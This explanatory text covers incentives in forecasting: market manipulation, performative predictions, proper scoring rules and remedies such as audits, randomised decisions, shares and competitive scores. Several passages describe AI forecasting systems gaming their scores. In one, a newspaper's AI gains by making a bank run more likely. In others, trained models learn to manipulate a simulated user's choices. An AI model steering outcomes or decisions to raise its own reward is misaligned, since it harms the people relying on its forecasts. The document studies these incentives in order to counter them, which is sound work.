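An evaluator should first list who could cause the event, prevent it or alter the reading that settles the contract. For the launch, that means engineers, testers and managers, and perhaps a supplier. The organiser can bar them from trading, or limit each person's contracts against the launch so that they would pay her less than she would gain from its success. The limit has to cover accounts held by friends, which is hard to enforce. If a contract depends on a measurement, the organiser can settle it on the median reading from several instruments, so that a cheat would have to tamper with more than one.

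She should then compare the cost of moving the price with the value of the decision. The expected loss from pushing the price is roughly half the number of contracts needed multiplied by the price change. If 221 contracts move the price by 5 cents, the loss is about $5.50, and nobody should base a $100,000 budget decision on that price alone. If the same push took 400,000 contracts, it would cost about $10,000. Total trading volume is a poor substitute for this calculation, because a market that traded heavily last month can have very few offers today. A large position held by one trader also matters, particularly if it exceeds any stake that trader has on the other side.

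Finally, the evaluator should check whether a sudden move lasts and whether any news explains it. A jump that disappears within days, with no news in between, probably carried little information. A jump that lasts is harder to interpret, since three quarters of the gap that Rasooly and Rozzi created at random remained a week later. An average price over the past month would have included most of their distortion too. Asking a forecaster who hasn't seen the price, or finding the same question on a site with different users, is more useful. If the internal market jumps from 0.60 to 0.70 and an outside forecaster with the same project file stays at 0.60, the manager should find out who bought before she acts on the new price.

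## Evaluating forecasts that change what they predict

A trader who pushes up a price to save her project has a motive besides accuracy. But even a forecaster who wants only a good score can come to prefer one outcome if publishing her forecast affects what happens.

Suppose the engineer's forecast goes to the whole company. A high number persuades suppliers and sales staff to commit to the launch date, which makes an on-time launch more likely. If she publishes r, the chance of shipping on time becomes

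0.3 + 0.5r

Suppose that publishing a forecast of 0.2 makes an event's chance 0.4, publishing 0.9 makes it 0.75, and publishing 0.6 makes it 0.6. Of these, only 0.6 is a self-consistent forecast, meaning a probability that is still correct after people have reacted to its publication. Machine-learning researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes "performative", a term from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues.

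### Whether a correct public forecast exists

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the outcome it predicts more likely, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast makes the outcome less likely, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home on election day because forecasters call the win almost certain.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern speculated that such reactions would always invalidate public forecasts, making prediction impossible in much of social life. Two papers published in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon on elections, showed that he was wrong. Both proved that a self-consistent forecast, one that stays accurate after people react to it, can exist (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, *Forecasting with Feedback*, 2024).

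For a yes-or-no event, the argument can be made with a graph that has the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance of the event on the vertical axis. The curve can't start below 0 or end above 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

When people's reaction changes abruptly at some forecast value, there may be no self-consistent forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% triggers the care and so is too high, while any other forecast is too low. Under the quadratic reward, a forecaster who wants only accuracy does best by reporting exactly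 70%. That is as close as she can get to 90% without triggering the care, so the patients don't receive it.

There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, gives an example in which a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each turn out to be correct, so the newspaper could choose between a fairly safe bank and a probable collapse without publishing a false number. The quadratic reward gives the system a reason to make a run more likely. Its expected reward is highest, at 0.95, when it reports 1, which raises the chance of a run to about 0.95. A report of 0.1 has an expected reward of 0.91.

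### Why wanting accuracy is enough to distort the forecast

The engineer's expected quadratic reward is 1 − q + 2qr − r², where q is the chance after publication. Substituting 0.3 + 0.5r for q leaves

0.7 + 0.1r

The forecaster's reward keeps rising as her report r increases to 1. She earns 0.76 if she honestly reports 0.6. If she reports 1, the true chance becomes 0.8 and she earns 0.80, even though her forecast is 0.2 too high. She has no bonus and no wish to impress anyone, and she can influence the launch only through the number she publishes.

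As with sabotage, a forecaster gains from exaggerating because honest forecasts score better when events are more predictable. Near the self-consistent forecast, a small exaggeration barely reduces her accuracy, but it moves the event towards certainty and so raises her expected score. The exceptions are when the forecast has no influence or the event has an even chance.

The table varies the influence, which is how much the chance rises for each unit added to the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 0.6 in every row.

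| Influence | Best report | Chance after publication | Error | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.760 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.760 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.761 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.768 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.920 |

The error shrinks in the last row because the forecast affects the event so strongly that predicting it with certainty makes it almost certain. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would rate that forecaster highly and miss how much she had changed the outcome.

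Forecasters have less incentive to distort self-defeating forecasts. If the chance were 0.9 − 0.5r, the self-consistent forecast would again be 0.6. Reporting 0.575 would maximize the expected reward, but would raise it by only about 0.001.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are reactions under which the only self-consistent forecast is not the best report. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the chance that the best report is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside reports of 0 or 1. They also show that for a yes-or-no event under the quadratic reward, the error is at most the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5, so it can't exceed half the influence.

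Their simulations with five possible outcomes used 948 randomly generated reactions. The average error was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. These were toy models with linear reactions, so they show that large errors are possible but not how often real forecasts have them.

### Rules and audits that narrow the gap

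For yes-or-no events, a different proper score can make the error as small as the evaluator likes, provided that she knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence. The method is to make misreporting expensive compared with what the forecaster gains by shifting the event. One such rule pays

e^(Kr) × (1/K + 1 − r) if the product ships, and e^(Kr) × (1/K − r) if it is late

where K is a number the manager chooses. The error is then the influence divided by K. With an influence of 0.5 and K = 10, the engineer reports 0.70 and the true chance is 0.65.

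The drawback is that the penalty for the same misreport varies greatly with the forecaster's belief. With K = 10, the penalty is about 3,000 times as large at a belief of 0.9 as at 0.1. Cutting the error to 0.01 requires K = 50, and the ratio then exceeds 200 quadrillion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect to some degree. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small given only a limit on the influence.

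Diluting each person's influence is more practical. Suppose ten engineers forecast the launch, the manager publishes only their average, and each engineer gets the quadratic reward for her own number. Each then has a tenth of a lone forecaster's influence, so when all ten choose their best reports, they report about 0.61 instead of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets in which every trader is small. They also show that some training methods for AI systems settle on self-consistent forecasts, because each update treats the event's current probability as fixed. Starting from 0.5, such a system would move to 0.55, then 0.575, and eventually to 0.6.

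*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits. In one of its models, the event's probability moves towards the forecast, as in the engineer's case, and the chance of a failed audit grows with the square of the misreport. The engineer reports 0.70 if the expected penalty is half the squared misreport, and 0.61 if the penalty is ten times that. Under a strictly proper score, no finite penalty makes her report exactly 0.6. Replacing that score with a flat fee and keeping the audit does, because she can then no longer raise her score by changing the event's probability.

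The flat fee relies entirely on the audit, which has to establish what the forecaster believed. The audit must also compare the forecast with the right probability. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts push the event back towards an even chance, and the standard of honesty is the probability before publication. If that probability is 0.8, publishing 0.8 lowers the true chance to about 0.69. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.73, but an auditor applying Chan's standard would penalise it.

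### Forecasts that depend on a decision

The manager can try to remove the influence by asking what will happen under each choice she might make. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through her choice, a forecast that assumes a given choice can't change its own outcome. But the choices have to be specific. If the choice is just "use a contractor", the forecast might still influence which contractor she hires.

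As with cancelled projects, though, the manager can score only the forecast for the option she takes. Suppose her own team would finish on time with probability 0.5 and a contractor with probability 0.25, and she picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the engineer forecasts both honestly, the manager picks the team, and the engineer expects $75 from a quadratic reward of up to $100. If the engineer instead gives the team a 0.2 chance, the manager hires the contractor, and the engineer expects $81.25. The team never does the work, so the false forecast can't be checked against a result.

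Unlike Boutilier's experts, the engineer doesn't care about the decision itself. She steers the manager towards the contractor only because his failure is easier to predict. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this is a general problem. If the manager always takes the option with the best forecast, no score that treats success and failure alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead her to the best option. There are three main ways around the result.

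#### Randomising the decision

The manager can choose at random, giving each option some positive probability, and divide the reward by the probability of the option she took. Suppose she takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. The division exactly offsets how rarely the manager takes an option, so the engineer expects the full quadratic reward for both forecasts. She expects $156.25 if she reports honestly and $147.25 if she claims 0.2 for the team.

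In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) characterise every proper score for every decision rule, including random ones. They also confirm that if the manager decides without randomness, no score can give the forecaster a strict reason to be honest about all the options.

In the example, the manager chooses the worse option one time in twenty and can owe up to $2,000 for a forecast. If she chose it only once in a thousand times, the largest payment would be $100,000. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to letting a random number decide that they take a terrible option, and may not know their exact probability of choosing each option. The method therefore suits a choice between two acceptable suppliers much better than a choice about safety.

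#### Giving the forecaster a share in the result

A score can also openly reward success. Suppose the manager offers the engineer 200 shares, each of which pays $1 if the product ships on time. The first share is almost free, and the price rises steadily to $1 for the last. The engineer buys until the price equals the probability she gives to shipping on time. If she recommends the team, she buys 100 shares for $25 and expects them to pay $50, a profit of $25. If she recommends the contractor, her expected profit is $6.25. She therefore recommends the option she thinks is more likely to succeed, and the number of shares she buys shows how likely she thinks success is.

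The payment is the same as under the earlier safeguard against sabotage, which deducts $100 from the quadratic reward if the launch is late. Chen and Kash credit Othman and Sandholm with deriving a rule of this form. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from unusual cases, every proper rule for a recommendation and forecast amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If several experts take part, the manager shouldn't let them bet against the project, because they would profit from bad advice.

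Shares can reveal only the expected value of the recommended option. Rewarding the expert for anything else, such as the exact chance of each outcome, would again give the expert a reason to favor predictable options. The manager must also be able to measure how good each outcome was for her, which is easier for revenue than for the welfare of patients. Because shares give the expert a stake in the outcome, a risk-averse expert will also have reason to hedge.

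#### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and paying each her own proper score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, whatever one gains the other loses. If both are honest, each expects a payment of zero whichever option the manager takes, so neither has a reason to prefer an option that is easy to predict.

In the simplest version, for each option the manager believes the higher of the two forecasts. If one engineer says 0.2 for the team and her colleague honestly says 0.5, the manager still picks the team, and the first engineer expects to lose $9. If she says 0.6 for the contractor, the manager hires him, and she expects to lose $12.25 to a colleague who said 0.25. If both understated the team's chance by the same amount, either could profit by telling the truth.

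Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager takes her best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Forecasters do strictly better by being honest about the options she might take, while for the rest they merely have no reason to lie. She can extend the strict incentive to more options by choosing among them at random, leaving out any she finds unacceptable. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat outcomes, options and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition can produce the equilibrium result. The method also works for large sets of options, because the manager can compare two groups of options, keep the better group and divide it again.

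A manager may not always want to believe the higher forecast. Averaging the forecasts instead works with two forecasters, but with ten, a single honest one may have too little influence. If nine say the team has no chance, the tenth can raise the average to at most 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024) proves that averaging works for larger groups if forecasters can cooperate to exploit a lie.

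Hudson tested the idea on small AI models that predicted eight outcomes for each of eight possible actions. Training deliberately let the models learn from how their predictions affected the choice of action. Models scored on their own became the most accurate about whichever action the simulated user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's results also levelled off early. Models trained with competitive scores improved on both measures of accuracy, and the user got better results.

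A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model stopped the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive for it. The results held up when Hudson changed the score, the number of forecasters and the way the user combined their predictions, but all the tests used the same artificial setting.

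The main objection concerns the proof's assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose everyone knows that the team has a 0.5 chance. The engineer has seen evidence that the contractor's chance is 0.45, while her colleague believes and reports 0.1. If she honestly reports 0.45, the manager picks the team and she expects to win nothing. If she reports 0.51, the manager hires the contractor and she expects to win about $12 from her colleague. She has steered the manager to the worse option because she knows more about it than her colleague does. Hudson acknowledges that relaxing the assumption is left for future work.

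A simpler arrangement avoids this difficulty by splitting the job between two experts. One recommends an option and receives shares in the result. The other forecasts what will happen if the manager follows the recommendation, and receives an ordinary proper score. Neither gains by misleading the manager, even if they know different things. But it works only for a manager who wants the highest expected value and can measure it. Hudson's competition also works for managers with other preferences, such as refusing any option with more than a small chance of disaster.

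| Remedy | What the forecaster has a strict reason to report honestly | What the manager needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | The forecast for every option | A real chance of taking each option | She sometimes takes a bad option |
| Shares in the result | The best option and its expected value | A measure of how good the outcome was | No details about other features of the outcome |
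| Competitive scores | The forecast for the option taken | Two or more equally informed forecasters | A better-informed forecaster can steer the choice |

All three remedies address only an interest that comes from the score. If the engineer also wants the contractor hired because he is her brother, competitive scores won't cancel that interest.

### Why an uncertain reaction makes the best forecast biased

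A forecaster may have to predict a quantity without knowing how strongly people will react to the forecast. Suppose a product is on course to launch ten weeks late. The manager is equally likely to ignore the engineer's forecast or to cut one week of work for every week of delay it predicts. The engineer wants to minimise her average squared error.

If the engineer forecasts a delay of 6⅔ weeks, the product will be either 10 or 3⅓ weeks late. Her forecast is right on average, but it will be wrong by 3⅓ weeks either way. If she forecasts 6 weeks, the product will be either 10 or 4 weeks late. The average delay is then 7 weeks, so her forecast is a week too low, but her average squared error falls from 11.1 to 10. Forecasting a longer delay makes the outcome harder to predict because the manager reacts more strongly if he responds, so she accepts some bias to reduce that uncertainty.

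Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu derive the general result. For a decision-maker who takes the forecast at face value, write D for the distance between the target and where things are heading, μ for the average strength of her reaction and τ² for its variance. The outcome then exceeds the best forecast, on average, by

D × τ² / (τ² + (1 + μ)²)

In the example, D is 10, μ is 0.5 and τ² is 0.25, which gives a bias of one week. The bias disappears if the reaction is predictable, because the forecaster can then allow for it exactly. It also disappears if nobody acts on the forecast.

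The bias can persist even if the manager knows how the engineer makes her forecasts. Suppose the manager corrects half of the expected delay on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The product then ends up 5 weeks late on average, but the engineer's forecast in equilibrium is 4 weeks. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu assume that the strength of the reaction doesn't depend on how bad the situation is, and they consider only equilibria in which the forecast is linear in the underlying situation. If the reaction is too uncertain, no such equilibrium exists.

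#### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Policymakers use the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts to set interest rates, which then affect inflation. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu examined the staff's forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead. The average error over ten-year windows stayed positive or negative for long periods and changed sign more than once.

They also ran the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on ten-year windows of data from 1974 to 2016. The slope, which should be 1 for an unbiased forecaster, was around 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, then dropped temporarily and returned to around 1 by the end of the 1990s. It was clearly negative by the mid-2000s and indistinguishable from zero in roughly the last quarter of the period.

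The model can produce both patterns. The best forecast is biased towards the target, too low when inflation is heading above it and too high when inflation is heading below it. The slope depends on how policymakers react. If they fully offset expected deviations on average, inflation averages the target regardless of the forecast, and the slope is zero. With an average reaction of 0.98 and a variance of 0.1, the slope is 1.05 if policymakers take the forecast at face value and −0.22 if they interpret it correctly.

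This evidence shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't establish it. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu did not estimate the strength or variance of the Federal Reserve's reactions, and they say that other factors could contribute. Carlos Capistrán attributed the changing bias to a shift in which errors the Federal Reserve most wanted to avoid, while other researchers interpreted it as a breakdown of rationality. The staff also base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates, so a forecast can miss because policymakers chose a different path. The feedback still complicates Gemmi and Valchev's use of these forecasts as a neutral benchmark, since staff who gain nothing by standing out may have another reason to bias their forecasts.

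#### What this does to tests for bias

The usual tests of a track record assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy can fail the regression test, and an estimate of which errors she fears most may reflect the manager's reactions instead. In the ten-week example, the delays the engineer forecasts are too short on average, and a manager could easily mistake this for hope.

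The direction of the errors can help to separate wishful forecasts from those that allow for the manager's reaction. An engineer who hopes for an early launch should be too optimistic whether a project is running late or early. One who allows for an uncertain reaction should predict too short a delay for late projects and too small a lead for early ones. The manager can test this by sorting past projects by whether they were heading for an early or late launch before she acted, using information from that time. But an engineer who likes to forecast numbers near the target would also produce the second pattern.

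The apparent error can be much larger when people act on a warning. Suppose the engineer gives 40 products a 0.3 chance of shipping on time, the manager adds testers to all of them, and 32 ship on time. The forecasts look 0.5 too low, although they may have been right about what would have happened without the testers.

### What the evaluator can do

The manager can **withhold the forecast** by leaving the sealed private report described earlier unopened until the product has shipped or missed its date. The forecast then can't change the event, so the ordinary score and the usual tests apply. The manager can't use a sealed forecast to make a decision, but she could seal the forecasts for a random fifth of products and use the rest. The sealed forecasts would test the engineer's judgment, although they wouldn't show what the engineer reports when she knows people will react.

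For the 40 products in the last example, the manager could have asked for conditional forecasts, giving the chance of shipping with extra testers and the chance without them. If the engineer had answered 0.8 and 0.3, her record would show that her forecasts for the option taken were correct. The manager would still need to use one of the three remedies to deal with the engineer's incentive to steer the decision.

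If the manager makes some decisions at random, she can score forecasts for options she would otherwise never take. She can also measure the effect of publication directly by choosing at random which forecasts to publish. If publishing raises the chance of shipping from 0.6 to 0.7, she needs about 350 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A weather service or a large online platform could collect that many cases, but few managers could.

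The manager should record what response the engineer assumed, what she decided and when. She can then compare forecasts with outcomes only where the assumed response actually happened. This takes little effort, but the remaining cases may be unusual. Suppose the engineer gives each of 100 products a 0.6 chance of shipping without extra testers. Half of them have a 0.4 chance and half a 0.8 chance, and the manager can tell which are which. If she adds testers to the weaker half, only the other 50 can be compared with the forecast. About 80% of those will ship, so the engineer will look too pessimistic even though her forecasts were right on average. The manager would get a fairer sample if she decided at random whether to add testers to a few products where either choice is acceptable.
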